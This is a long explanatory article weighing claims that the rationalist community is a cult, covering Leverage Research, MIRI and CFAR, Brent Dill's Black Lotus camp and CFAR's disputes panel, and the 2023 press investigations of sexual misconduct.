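# Accusations that the rationalist community is a cult

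## The rationalist community and three versions of the charge

The rationalist community is a loose network of people and organisations, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, who share an interest in thinking more clearly and a fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. It began in the comments of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgement. According to Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor, set up a separate forum, LessWrong, in 2009. His series of essays on how to think better, the Sequences, became the community's founding text. He also wrote a 660,000-word serial novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which brought in hundreds more people.

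Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in Berkeley, runs workshops on reasoning. Effective altruism (EA), a separate movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, shares many people and donors with the rationalist community. The New York Times reporter Cade Metz wrote in *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) that the rationalist and EA movements had together put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI companies, research labs and think tanks.

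Many members also live, work and date within the community, so a quarrel at work can affect their home life. Scott Alexander, one of its best-known bloggers, lives on a street with five other rationalist families and a small rationalist school, and he says the Bay Area community has its own parties, dating sites, holidays and choir. Since about 2022 it has had a headquarters of sorts in Lighthaven, a former Berkeley hotel that the organisation behind LessWrong bought for $16.5 million.

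Critics have called the community a cult for years, and the word covers at least three claims. Some mean that the whole community is a cult, or a religion with a cult's faults. Others think the community itself is fairly ordinary but keeps producing small groups that are cults. And some members suspect that rationalists have about as much abuse and crime as anyone else, and that outsiders notice because the details are strange. Evidence for one claim may do little to support another. The Ruffian, a newsletter, reports that the Zizians, a violent splinter group, came to despise mainstream rationalists and disrupted their events. The Zizians are therefore poor evidence that the mainstream is a cult, though they could still be good evidence that it produces cults.

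### What counts as a cult

Scholars have no settled definition of a cult. *Understanding Cult Membership*, an essay on a website devoted to Jonestown, notes that researchers' criteria vary greatly and that some of the traits also appear in mainstream groups. The Parliament of Victoria's *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups*, a list from a hearing in Australia, warns against its use as a "cult scale" or a definitive checklist.

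Much recent research sets doctrine aside and asks what a group does to its members. Tinelli, Destratis and colleagues (2026), in *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?*, define such abuse as a systematic process in which leaders and other members repeatedly use abusive strategies to dominate people, restructure their identity and keep them dependent. They list six strategies:

- isolation
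- control and manipulation of information
- control over personal life
- emotional abuse
- indoctrination into an absolute belief system
- imposition of a unique and extraordinary authority

On this account, the strategies are intentional and prolonged, and their purpose is to subjugate. This is a demanding standard, since a household of idealists that loses touch with everyone else may be harmed without anyone having planned it. "High-demand group" is a looser and more neutral term for a group that takes over much of its members' time, relationships and beliefs. It leaves open whether the members are worse off.

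### The whole community as a cult

The best-known recent statement of this view comes from Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain who watched rationalism and EA grow at the university. He asked The New York Times "how much more cult-y does it have to be", given the billions at stake and the lives this "eccentric vision" has changed. He argues that cultish and fundamentalist religions get people to ignore the problems in front of them and focus on a fantastical future.

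Metz reports several parallels with religion. People meet at Lighthaven every Tuesday evening to read and discuss the Sequences. Each December, hundreds gather for a winter solstice celebration with songs and stories. At a recent one, the master of ceremonies told the audience that if humanity fails to meet the threats before it, "100 percent of the children will die". Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, told Metz that religion is text, story and ritual, and that all three apply to the rationalist community.

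In 2023, Bloomberg quoted several former members on "cult-like" dynamics. One of them, Qiaochu Yuan, spoke of feeling "cosmically significant". This testimony is stronger evidence than a resemblance between a reading group and a Bible study, because it concerns how membership affected a person. It still falls well short of showing the six strategies, since people can feel cosmically significant without anyone controlling them.

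The charge returned in the autumn of 2026 as AI risk moved into politics. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, used the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to introduce a history of the community, with chapters headed "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles", and argued that this history matters now that the community's alumni want the public's trust on AI. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, went further and called everyone else in the field "a smokescreen" for a core group around Yudkowsky. Both are opinion pieces, and both express the worry that a small, strange group has a large say in policy. That worry would be fair to raise about any faction, whether or not anyone calls it a cult.

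Rationalists object most to the religious vocabulary. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, the LessWrong writer ZMD asked Metz why he had called the community's concerns about AI "near-religious" and, in an audio commentary, described the case for imminent human-level AI as "an argument based on faith". Metz answered that nobody knew how to build such a system and that lay readers needed to know that. ZMD replied that an uncertain argument from trends is not a leap of faith, and cited Geoffrey Hinton, the deep learning pioneer who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and whose own impression of the existential threat is above 50 percent. Metz countered that many of Hinton's students disagree with him. They do, but Hinton reached his view independently of the rationalists, and a belief that eminent outsiders reach on their own is weak evidence of indoctrination.

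In *What makes something a cult?*, Travis M. examined which traits people associate with cults, using answers from users of an online cult assessment tool, 1,528 of whom had completed it. Among people rating a group they belonged to or had left, calling the group a cult correlated most weakly with unusual predictions about the future (0.36), followed by unusual practices (0.41), and most strongly with discouraging members from seeking outside information. These are the perceptions of people who chose to use such a tool, so they can't establish which groups do harm. They suggest that Epstein relies on the features that matter least to people with inside experience, and says little about conformity or access to outside information.

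### The ten warning signs

In October 2025 a LessWrong member answered the Times article by testing the community against the first list of cult warning signs from a web search.

Three of the ten signs concern authority: absolute authoritarianism, a leader who is always right, and a leader who is the only source of truth. The member replied that the community has no leadership to obey, that every rationalist disagrees with Yudkowsky about something, and that a good critique of a popular writer is one of the fastest ways to gain status. On tolerance of criticism, the member cited a contest that paid people for the best arguments against EA. On finances, the member cited GiveWell, an EA charity that publishes its records and a page of its own mistakes. On leaving, the member cited the "post-rationalists", who gave up on the project and mostly kept their friends. The member conceded one sign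 outright, the feeling of never being good enough, and admitted to sharing it.

The remaining answers are less convincing. On abuse of members, the writer acknowledged incidents of sexual harassment but confidently denied, without giving figures, that abuse is more common than elsewhere, forms a pattern or is covered up. Another sign is the existence of records, books or articles documenting abuses by the leader or group. The writer answered no, taking this to mean complaints by rationalists about their critics. On the ordinary reading the answer is yes, since journalists and former members have published a good deal on the subject.

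The wording of the sign about unreasonable fears of the outside world varies between lists. The post's version mentions conspiracies and persecutions. A nearly identical list by the cult consultant Rick Ross, which Women of Grace's *How to Spot a Cult* reproduces, adds "impending catastrophe". That addition is awkward for a community whose central worry is human extinction, but the sign applies only if the fear is unreasonable, and the two sides already disagreed about that.

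A commenter raised a more general difficulty by answering the same ten questions as a loyal Mormon would. On authoritarianism, the commenter noted that members hold votes of confidence every year. On intolerance of questions, the commenter cited a church guide that encourages young people to ask them. The church passed on nearly every point, so a pass based on members' own answers shows very little. Survey data support this, since Travis M. found that current members were less likely than former ones to call a group a cult even when they described its traits in the same way. The objection discredits self-assessment as a method, but it gives no reason to think the community would fail if an outsider did the scoring.

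One reply, *Yes, Rationalism is a Cult*, argued the opposite. It defined a cult as an ideology that wins support through "anti-epistemology", meaning habits that hide inconsistencies from its believers. Its examples were LessWrong's voting system, which buries some dissent by giving established users more votes, and the thought experiment about saving a drowning child that effective altruists often use to introduce their ideas. Commenters pointed out that a supermarket would also qualify. The author agreed that nearly every large group does, and rated rationalism five out of ten and Mormonism nine, but described the numbers as random. A definition this broad can't support the accusation. One commenter made the better point that the community scores above zero on some of the ten signs, and that merely average cultishness is a poor result for people whose stated purpose is finding the truth.

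### A community that produces cults

The claim that cult-like groups grow out of the rationalist community has the most detailed support. *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults* (Read, 2025), by a journalist outside the community, called it a "breeding ground" for such groups. Many insiders agree, and one of them has given the fullest explanation.

Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in August 2025, draws on interviews with ten people associated with various groups, including the Zizians, the research organisation Leverage Research and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. Brennan also spoke to people who knew the community's early years. Brennan is a rationalist and presided over the solstice celebration that Metz described. The interviewees included exes and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. People who distrust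 reporters talked to Brennan because of these ties, which also give Brennan a stake in the answer. Brennan estimates that there are perhaps half a dozen very strange groups, some of them harmless, and regards the wider community as "remarkably functional".

The explanation starts with the Sequences, which imply that an art of better thinking exists, that it will solve a reader's problems, and that those who master it will help shape the future of humanity. Brennan says flatly that this isn't true. Newcomers who hope for an authority to remake their minds and assign them a role find ordinary people with a few techniques from statistics and therapy workbooks. Yudkowsky has kept his distance from community-building and shows little interest in becoming that authority, which leaves room for someone else to do so.

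The promise appeals most to people with serious problems, such as mental illness, past abuse, unemployment, or families that have cut them off. They are easier to mistreat and less able to leave. But vulnerability can't fully explain the harm, as the case of Mike Blume shows. Blume was depressed, lonely and out of work when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. It was a high-demand group, and he got out of bed in the mornings because he thought the future of the universe depended on it. Living there did him good, and he learned to program and recovered.

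Brennan thinks the difference came largely from what people did all day. People in and close to the groups that went wrong remembered tense ten-hour conversations about each other's motives, including one about whether eating the last chip was a sign that someone meant to let their comrades down in future. Members of Benton House remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and playing calibration games. Within Leverage Research too, teams with a practical goal did better than those that spent their time on debugging, which meant long conversations intended to find and fix faults in a person's thinking or motives. CFAR also works on people's minds, but it mostly tries its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time and drops the ones that don't seem to help.

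Rationalists prize "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on whatever follows from a belief, and "agency", a readiness to break with convention in pursuit of a goal. Together, these virtues add to the danger by removing the ordinary checks on a bad argument. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage Research and the Zizians, told Brennan that rationalists who distrust conventional experts often "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Belief in an approaching AI catastrophe makes nearly any sacrifice look worthwhile, and people without the skills for AI safety work may attach themselves to any project that seems to offer them a part in it. Isolation adds to the danger because nobody is left to tell them that their conclusions are absurd.

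Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves caused the harm, which puts them at odds with much of the scholarship. Tinelli and colleagues describe a field that has shifted its focus from ideology to abusive practices, and in their account a charismatic leader is central to most abusive groups. Leverage Research fits that account poorly. People who had been there told Brennan that it had no single wrongdoer and that members of the worst teams were both victims and perpetrators. People can be wrong about why they did something, but a theory built around a manipulative leader would miss a group like this, and the rationalist community seems to produce such groups.

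Yudkowsky had described part of the mechanism in 2007, before LessWrong existed. He argued in *Every Cause Wants To Be a Cult* that even a good cause with no hidden flaw can go bad, because people favour their own side and a group will become cultish unless it steadily resists that tendency. Another essay from the same month, on the "evaporative cooling" of group beliefs, explained how a setback can make a group more extreme, because the moderates leave first and no longer restrain the rest. Tinelli and colleagues report similar sorting in abusive groups, where doubters drop out early and leave a more conformist membership behind. The community therefore had the warning in its founding text, but reading it evidently did not protect everyone.

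Brennan's comparisons between groups make the account more persuasive than a list of scandals would be. But nearly all of them compare rationalists with other rationalists. The exception is a remark that other Bay Area groups with no link to rationalism also become obsessed with the inner workings of the mind. The comparisons help to explain why one rationalist house turned out better than another, but they don't show that rationalists form bad groups more often than other people do, which the "so many" in the article's title presupposes.

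### Ordinary troubles, unusual attention

One of Brennan's interviewees doubted it, suggesting that rationalists may be no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abusive workplaces, rape and even murder happen everywhere, this person argued, but a murder with an elaborate philosophical justification gets far more coverage than one without. The LessWrong member who worked through the ten signs argued similarly that some terrible things are bound to happen among thousands of people over about twenty years, and that the fair test is whether they happen more often than in other communities.

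That test requires a base rate, meaning how common such groups are in a comparable population, and nobody has one. *Some thoughts on the cults LW had*, another LessWrong post, originally drew lessons from the community's record and suggested that a place with fewer cults would also miss some of the most valuable odd ideas. A commenter asked how many users LessWrong has and how often cults form in general, and the author, who had no answer, deleted the lessons.

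Researchers who study abusive groups don't have the figure either. According to Tinelli and colleagues, the last systematic estimate is nearly twenty years old and found that more than 2.5 million people had been involved in such groups in North America. They know of no later prevalence study and no data for Europe. If that estimate is roughly right, abusive groups are common enough that half a dozen strange ones around a community of thousands might be unremarkable, but that number might also be several times the normal rate. The estimate is of people, whereas Brennan counts groups, and no one has published a reliable count of rationalists to compare with either.

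## Leverage Research and the dispute over MIRI and CFAR

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research, a nonprofit, in 2011. Its first form, now called Leverage 1.0, ran until June 2019. According to a public draft history by Leverage Research (2023), it had about 45 people at its peak and used some 140 person-years of work, and its nonprofit side cost $3.8 million. The researchers planned to understand people well enough to improve them, starting with themselves. This would make them better at understanding people, and they could then repeat the process.

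*Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, posted anonymously on LessWrong in September 2021, says that the group's stated purpose was eventually to take over US or global governance, and that members thought no other organisation had a workable plan for saving the world. Its author had befriended several members between 2016 and 2018. A person who spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 gave a similar description in the comments on *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*, recalling a plan for members to turn themselves into figures like Elon Musk.

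Leverage was separate from MIRI and CFAR, but it hired from the rationalist and EA communities and competed with their organisations. It helped run the Pareto Fellowship, a summer programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and hired 4 of the 18 fellows. Leverage's history attributes much of the later hostility to such rivalry, but acknowledges that the money involved was small. One of its examples is $8,000 that Leverage raised from a MIRI donor in 2013.

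### From charts to demons

Anders had devised Connection Theory in 2008. It explains what people do by their goals and their beliefs about how to reach them. Leverage Research's *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (2024) describes how researchers applied the theory by charting a person's mind. The researcher asked the person to name one of their activities, such as going to professional conferences, then asked what was good about it, then what was good about that, and so on down to a basic goal. The researcher also asked questions to find things the person felt unable to do, because the researchers thought a sense of powerlessness shaped many of the goals on the chart.

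People are often wrong in what they say about themselves, so in 2014 Leverage added belief reporting. The person resolved to tell the truth and then spoke a sentence aloud, often followed by its opposite. If the words came smoothly, the researcher concluded that the person believed them. Hesitation, shrugging or a feeling of resistance was taken to mean that the person did not. The researcher could then supply information that, according to the chart, should change a particular belief, and ask for a second report to see whether it had.

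Leverage's researchers also looked for changes in behaviour, which is a better test. But they did much of their checking by comparing one introspective report with another, among colleagues who shared a theory about what they would find. A person may hesitate over a sentence because it is false, because it is embarrassing, or because somebody is watching for hesitation.

People still acted on the results. In Brennan's example, someone who belief-reported not loving their partner might end the relationship, even if the report reflected only a passing irritation. Debugging sessions could last six hours or more, and a trainer who broke someone down in one might lie awake with panic attacks caused by her own sessions. The anonymous author had heard from people outside Leverage whom charting had helped greatly, and from people inside it who had charted a great deal and said that it left them dissociated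 and fragmented, which they found hard to reverse. The difference may be due to how much charting people did, or to whether they could go home afterwards.

Connection Theory turned out to be incomplete, and some researchers moved on to bodywork, in which a trainer touched the trainee. The anonymous author thought it sounded more like "energy work" than massage. Bodywork led to what Leverage calls intention research. Its researchers reported that they could learn to follow another person's attention, and that some could put that person's beliefs into words, either with a hand on the person's shoulder or from a distance.

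Part of this idea is ordinary, since people do pick up moods and habits from each other through expressions they barely notice. The problem arises when two readers disagree. According to Leverage's summary, one of them could often find a "lens element" in the other, a concept stuck in that person's attention, and their readings tended to agree more once it was gone. A group that settles disagreements this way will converge whether or not anyone is right. The method also gives a lot of power to whoever gets to say that someone else's perception is distorted.

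According to Brennan's interviewees, researchers then came to believe that mental processes, which they called "demons", could pass from one mind to another through microexpressions and other subconscious signals. They said the term was a metaphor at first, but many researchers gradually became convinced that the occult was a real and powerful way to manipulate the subconscious. Eventually, even deciding whose turn it was to pick up the groceries meant working around somebody's beliefs about magic. These beliefs combined with existing quarrels, and Leverage split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

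Leverage's own history covers the same events as Brennan's account but doesn't mention demons. According to the history, intention research began to produce a "surprising and unanticipated discoordination effect" in 2018, and some researchers seemed to be suffering from the work. Anders dissolved the project in June 2019 and gave people a month's notice. Leverage also attributes the breakup to inexperienced managers and to teams that had developed their own visions and no longer worked well together. In both accounts, the psychological research helped to destroy the group.

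The teams with practical goals fared better. Brennan's main example is the team that incubated Reserve, a cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency's success depends on whether it works and finds users, not on what its makers believe about each other's minds. Reserve was still connected to the larger project, though. The anonymous author says its founders hoped to raise money for Leverage and for Paradigm Academy, an affiliated training company.

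### Work, home and therapy

Perhaps half the members lived in the apartment complex near Lake Merritt, in Oakland, where they also worked. Nobody had to live there, but new members were especially encouraged to. The 2014 visitor remembered people "working" about 80 hours a week, which they saw as proof of how good their productivity coaching was.

The anonymous author's most serious claim was that paid members were expected to have charting and debugging sessions with a trainer who also supervised them, a role the author summed up as "manager + therapist". The same person would thus hear about a member's private fears and judge that member's work. A Leverage spokesperson replied on LessWrong that this was inaccurate and that neither charting nor debugging had ever been compulsory. A commenter answered that individual trainers had created a strong expectation, whatever the official policy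 was. These statements are compatible, because an optional session is hard to turn down when the person offering it also judges one's work.

Leverage introduced secrecy rules in April 2012 because it feared that others might misuse its discoveries and didn't know how powerful a cycle of self-improvement could become. The anonymous author described an agreement that forbade members to publish almost anything, and said that someone they knew had been sternly reprimanded for starting a personal blog on unrelated topics. The spokesperson said that Leverage had relaxed the policy in 2016 and that, as far as Anders could recall, nobody had ever been refused permission to post ordinary personal material. According to Leverage's own history, the rules did lead to an "extremely confusing pattern of communication" with the communities it recruited from. Communication also failed inside the project.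 By early 2019 several researchers had stopped telling Anders or the other teams about some of their work, so the people best placed to notice that a team was in trouble might not have known what it was doing.

The anonymous author also reported that Anders had dated subordinates. The spokesperson confirmed three long-term relationships with women who worked for Leverage or its affiliates, and said they were consensual. The author had no reason to doubt that, but considered the relationships questionable management. The author almost regretted raising the subject because readers gave it so much weight.

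### Curzi's account and Leverage's replies

Zoe Curzi, a former member, published *My Experience with Leverage Research* in October 2021. It covered 2017 to 2019, when the intention research took place. She listed her symptoms of trauma, which were like those people report after leaving cults. She wrote that Leverage had been "very good at convincing me that I was wrong", and that after leaving she needed years to trust herself again. She said that people who left signed an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of the organisation. She also wrote about the fear that people could implant demonic mental processes in each other, and about someone who had a psychotic break.

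LessWrong readers wondered how colleagues could have missed the signs in a man who believed Immanuel Kant was teaching him live across time. One commenter thought this might have little to do with Leverage, and described an acquaintance who said God was talking to him through his cereal box. A friend who heard him say it had assumed it was a metaphor. That mistake must be even easier in a group that talks about demons and hasn't settled how literally to take them.

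The 2014 visitor confirmed much of what Curzi wrote and found the rest consistent with what they had seen, but had not encountered a non-disclosure agreement or any talk of demons. That fits the timing, since the visit was about three years before the period Curzi described.

Leverage responded with an inquiry led by a board member of Paradigm. LessWrong's *Leverage Research* reproduces the inquiry's summary. The inquiry contacted 45 current and former team members and interviewed 15, almost all of whom called their experience positive overall. They disagreed with Curzi's general picture of Leverage, but most thought she was honestly trying to convey what had happened to her and that others had been through something similar. The inquiry estimated that three to five of about 43 members had very negative experiences.

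Someone from an affiliated company, who had interviewed a third of those contacted, estimated that this is roughly one person in ten. The true proportion could be higher, because people who had been badly hurt had good reasons not to talk to such an inquiry. But the interviewees' enthusiasm is hard to dismiss, because many also described bad periods and still said they would do it again.

In its history, Leverage accepts that Curzi had genuine negative experiences but disputes her account "on much of the substance and implication". It calls *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*, by a former member named Cathleen, the most accurate account so far, though it also counts Cathleen among the people who had very negative experiences. Leverage lists among its mistakes disdain for conventional wisdom, too much tolerance of conflict and too much faith in psychological solutions, and most of its critics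 would agree with all of these. Leverage and its critics still disagree about how many people were harmed, how freely they took part and whether Curzi's experience was typical.

Leverage's defenders also complained about how rationalists had treated it. An employee who joined after 2019 wrote on LessWrong that the organisation had suffered years of bullying, harassment and public ridicule, and that calling it a cult was a way to avoid understanding it. The employee added that outsiders could also call rationalists a cult, given their group houses and hero-worship of Yudkowsky. A commenter replied that spending time with other rationalists is very different from mandatory therapy with one's supervisor. The complaint about hostility had some basis, since several prominent rationalists offered a $100,000 bounty for information about Leverage after Curzi's post, and at first they wanted only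 negative information. Such an offer is likely to bring out true stories, but it also discourages people with happy memories from sharing them.

Leverage was a high-demand group by the end, though many members seem to have accepted its demands because they believed the work would make them more capable.

### Taylor's comparison

Many rationalists could regard Leverage's problems as separate from their own community. Aella, a writer in the community, commented that established rationalist communities had excellent norms that prevented the sort of thing that happened at Leverage, and that the danger came from isolated subgroups with strong leaders. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, thought this was "definitely false". In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she argued that most of what people considered bad at Leverage had also happened around those two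 organisations at about the same time.

Taylor didn't want to call either place a cult. She thought ordinary companies often damage their employees' mental health too, and that the details matter more than the label. She had turned down a job at Google for MIRI, enjoyed the research and made many of her friends through it.

Taylor's most serious evidence concerned mental illness. In October 2017 she had a psychotic break, which involved psychedelics taken in an attempt to fix several deep mental problems at once. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house, followed by months of severe depression. While ill, she believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. She knew of at least three other people in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR who had been in psychiatric institutions. At least one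 had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and at least one had worked with it for a shorter time. Another person, who had attended several CFAR events but worked for neither organisation, became very paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and went to jail. Taylor also mentioned two suicides, which she associated with the splinter group around Ziz.

She connected her own delusions to the atmosphere at work. In 2017 many people around her came to expect human-level AI within perhaps 5 to 15 years, and MIRI became secretive. Researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, in case the answer revealed a secret project. People discouraged her from publishing a blog post on when such AI might arrive, saying that open discussion among rationalists could bring it closer. She asked whether it was surprising that, after more than a year of being told a blog post might help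 to destroy the world, she came to believe she could destroy it with subtle movements of her mind.

The parallel with Leverage is strongest here, because both organisations feared that their discoveries were dangerous and so restricted what colleagues could tell each other. The restrictions were not necessarily unreasonable. A lab that really had dangerous results would need some rules of this kind, though its staff might still find them hard to live with.

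Taylor also described pressure to defer. When she doubted that advanced AI was close, someone in the community told her that she must think herself better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. She later added that Yudkowsky would strongly reject that way of arguing. Taylor was also collaborating with Michael Vassar, who was openly assessing the strengths and weaknesses of the community's leaders. According to Taylor, Anna Salamon of CFAR complained that Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head", and said that the community would struggle to act if its members didn't agree on a leader. Salamon said years later that she had been worried about bias, because Vassar's influence produced only downvotes, but Taylor had understood her differently at the time. Under either interpretation, the complaint is hard to reconcile with the common reply that rationalists gain status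 by criticising Yudkowsky.

Taylor thought Leverage had done better in one respect. Its members could talk fairly openly about the idea that people plant things in each other's minds, whereas people around MIRI and CFAR who raised it were told they were crazy. She believed this response left those most preoccupied with such ideas to deal with them alone, and made their psychoses worse. But she inferred that Leverage had a better record because she knew of no hospitalisations there. Brennan's interviews suggest almost the opposite, since open discussion of demons at Leverage seems to have helped turn a metaphor into a belief. Brennan also judged that CFAR never approached Leverage's level of dysfunction, although it had sometimes blurred the line between teaching, management and therapy.

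### What caused the breakdowns

Scott Alexander and several people from MIRI and CFAR answered Taylor in the comments. Alexander, a psychiatrist, put much more weight than she had on Vassar's influence and on psychedelics. The argument was mostly about who or what had contributed to her illness, rather than whether she had been ill.

Taylor's own account is consistent with both explanations. She mentions the psychedelics, lost sleep and well-meant help from friends that mostly made things worse. She says she had also joined the community's dissidents, considered CFAR corrupt and tried to form a breakaway group after her attempts to talk to CFAR failed. She wrote that there was a good deal of paranoia among both the dissidents and the leadership, and that at one point she had fantasies that a MIRI executive would assassinate her, though she would have bet heavily against it. She was therefore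 exposed to MIRI's secrecy, a circle of its harshest critics and drugs within the same period, and one person's breakdown can't show how much each of them mattered. It would help to know which of the other people hospitalised had worked under MIRI's rules, which had been close to Vassar and which had taken psychedelics.

Taylor acknowledged a further difficulty in holding MIRI or CFAR responsible. It was fairly clear who belonged to Leverage, but CFAR had a shifting set of events and invitations, and many of the people in her examples never worked for either CFAR or MIRI. She added that spreading responsibility in this way did not help anyone in a crisis.

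In the discussion of Leverage that autumn, Salamon described a recent CFAR event at which current and former staff tried to name as much as they could of what had happened at the organization, especially anything people had hidden. She had found it healing and hoped Leverage's former members could do something similar. CFAR's former curriculum director replied that he had turned down his invitation because he could not make himself believe he would be welcome or safe there, and that he wasn't the only former staff member who had stayed away.

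## Reports of sexual misconduct: CFAR in 2018 and Bloomberg in 2023

In 2018, two former partners accused Brent Dill, a rationalist who had volunteered and worked for CFAR, of abuse. Both were 19, and he was about twice their age. They said he had used drugs and emotional manipulation to push them into extreme sadomasochistic scenes, far beyond what they were comfortable with. CFAR later called the allegations credible and said it believed Dill had abused at least two partners physically, sexually and emotionally. Dill did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment in 2023.

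### Black Lotus

Dill led Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival in Nevada. Black Lotus fits the usual picture of an abusive group better than Leverage did, because one man had most of the power. Members used several shared frameworks, including one from the roleplaying game Mage: the Ascension, to get past social norms and take charge of their lives. Dill supposedly understood the frameworks best, which according to Brennan gave him a lot of control over the other members.

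He taught that people constantly deceive themselves and act from hidden selfish motives, with men mostly seeking sex and women mostly seeking resources for their children. When someone outside the camp was popular, he found or invented ways that person exploited the weak. One interviewee considered this teaching the worst harm Black Lotus did, above the sexual boundary violations and the pressure to take drugs. The interviewee needed a long time to trust people again.

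If a follower complained about his behaviour, Dill consulted several others. Even if three told him he was wrong, he would send a fourth who agreed with him to talk to the person who had complained. He also convinced some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that were true, almost any amount of their time, money or emotional energy would be well spent on curing him.

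Some members still value what they did there. One had spent years in a dead-end job before Dill put him in charge of building the camp. He worked sixteen-hour days leading a dozen people, and he was good at it. Another cherished the experiences the camp produced when Dill was away. Brennan thinks Black Lotus would have been fine without Dill.

### CFAR's disputes panel

Dill attended two CFAR workshops, helped at three other events and had friends on the staff. He sometimes spoke of wanting to take "control of CFAR", which staff understood at the time as an unwanted offer of help. Many of them found him manipulative, and they kept him out of some events but had no consistent policy. Nobody searched for his past writings online. CFAR believes that a search would have alarmed staff and might have shown that several earlier communities had thrown him out.

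In 2017 CFAR let Dill assist at a summer programme for high-school students. He invited a student, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, after persuading a CFAR employee to ask the director's permission. Other staff stepped in, but the student had already decided not to go. The student doesn't believe the invitation did any harm, but CFAR called it a clear violation of common-sense ethics. CFAR stopped inviting Dill to youth programmes but still admitted him to other events. The employee left CFAR in November 2018, by mutual agreement and partly because of this incident.

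In January 2018, one of Dill's former partners took her allegations to the Alumni Community Disputes Council, a panel that advised on who could attend CFAR events. One of its three volunteer members was a CFAR employee. In April the panel recommended against banning him, and CFAR's leaders followed the advice. They didn't know what the allegations were, because the panel had left them out of its report to protect privacy. CFAR later admitted that its leaders should have noticed that something was wrong anyway, since the report repeated Dill's stories about himself almost word for word and "largely read like a pro-Brent press release".

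The allegations became public in September 2018, in three posts on Medium. The panel responded by circulating a summary of its investigation, which called Dill "an ally" and praised his "rare kind of agency" and "sense of heroic responsibility". These compliments, in the community's own vocabulary, have no bearing on whether he had abused anyone. CFAR wrote in its first apology that the panel's email had named the accuser, who had trusted the panel to be discreet, and had wrongly claimed that the posts contained nothing new.

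CFAR disbanded the panel and provisionally banned Dill from its events. It said it would take this precaution after any such allegation, "proven or not". A LessWrong moderator later banned him from the forum for related patterns of argument and misbehaviour there, not directly for the allegations.

The first apology didn't mention Dill's work for CFAR, his friends on the staff or the youth programme. CFAR published those facts about six months later, in a fuller account that called its initial response "terribly inadequate". One LessWrong commenter thought CFAR had revealed as little as it could get away with and had said more only under public pressure. The full account's lead author replied that they had spent at least dozens of hours looking for bias in their own reasoning. Another commenter, who had privately urged CFAR to be more open, then accepted that the full account was candid.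 But they objected to the delay and thought the early statements had understated CFAR's mistakes. The full account is unusually frank, and much of what is publicly known about CFAR's failure comes from it. But the objection to the delay seems right, because CFAR must have known in September that Dill had worked for it.

*Community misconduct disputes are not about facts*, by a LessWrong member, uses the panel's report as an example. The post argues that people in such disputes rarely disagree about what happened and instead argue about the character of the accused and the accuser, and how much the accusation matters in light of both. According to the post, this discourages complaints about anything short of a catastrophe, because a person's whole place in the community is at stake. One commenter thought of about six disputes and found no disagreement over events in any of them. Another said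 that prosecutors also attack character, and a former defendant replied that the judge in his own trial had ignored such attacks and concentrated on the timeline. CFAR's panel had nobody in the role of judge, and CFAR acknowledged that it hadn't made sure the panel researched how to investigate alleged abuse. For instance, the panel had no policy on when to contact an accused person's other former partners.

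### The 2023 investigations

Dill's case reappeared in March 2023, in Ellen Huet's investigation for Bloomberg Businessweek. Huet interviewed eight women from the overlapping rationalist, EA and AI safety communities, and reported that sexual harassment and abuse were distressingly common there. Five women said that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. Several of the eight said that older, influential men took advantage of the acceptance of polyamory (having more than one partner with everyone's knowledge) to get more partners.

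The women described professional and social consequences for speaking up. One said that a prominent AI researcher had sexually abused her, and that after she confronted him she lost job offers, speaking engagements and invitations to AI events. People told her that her allegations were holding back AI safety, and one suggested that the "agentic" option would be to kill herself. A woman who had reported an AI researcher to the San Francisco police said that people questioned her mental health to discredit her. Angela Pang, by contrast, said that everyone believed her account of an assault, but that belief "wasn't enough".

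Huet argued that opportunists used the prospect of an AI catastrophe to excuse abuse. When one woman asked about stories of misconduct by male leaders, her peers treated the misconduct as a minor character flaw compared with the threat of an apocalypse. Huet also described how Jessica Taylor's work at MIRI had contributed to her psychotic episode.

A month earlier, TIME had published a similar investigation of effective altruism, based on more than 30 interviews. Seven women alleged misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault, and other people or documents from the time supported their accounts. The two groups of women probably overlap, since Sonia Joseph and Keerthana Gopalakrishnan appear in both articles. Joseph said that at a dinner when she was 22, a man about twice her age defended sexual relationships between adult men and young girls as a way to pass on knowledge. She told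 Bloomberg that he then followed her home and insisted on staying the night, and that she felt unsafe until he left.

In TIME's most detailed case, two women accused a man who helped run a shared house in San Francisco. They said that a mediator had urged them not to go to the police and had focused on the risk to his career. The man denied both allegations. The mediator told TIME that she believed the women but that they had misrepresented her words. She said she often advises against involving the police because it can traumatise people again.

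Organisations of all kinds protect men they consider valuable, so a mediator's worry about a career would not by itself be evidence for Huet's thesis. The remarks about AI safety are better evidence, because the people who made them weighed a particular woman's complaint against the future of humanity. Brennan's account of Dill is also better evidence, because Dill's followers made sacrifices for him on account of what he might one day do for the world. The women's accounts show that some people reasoned this way, but not how many.

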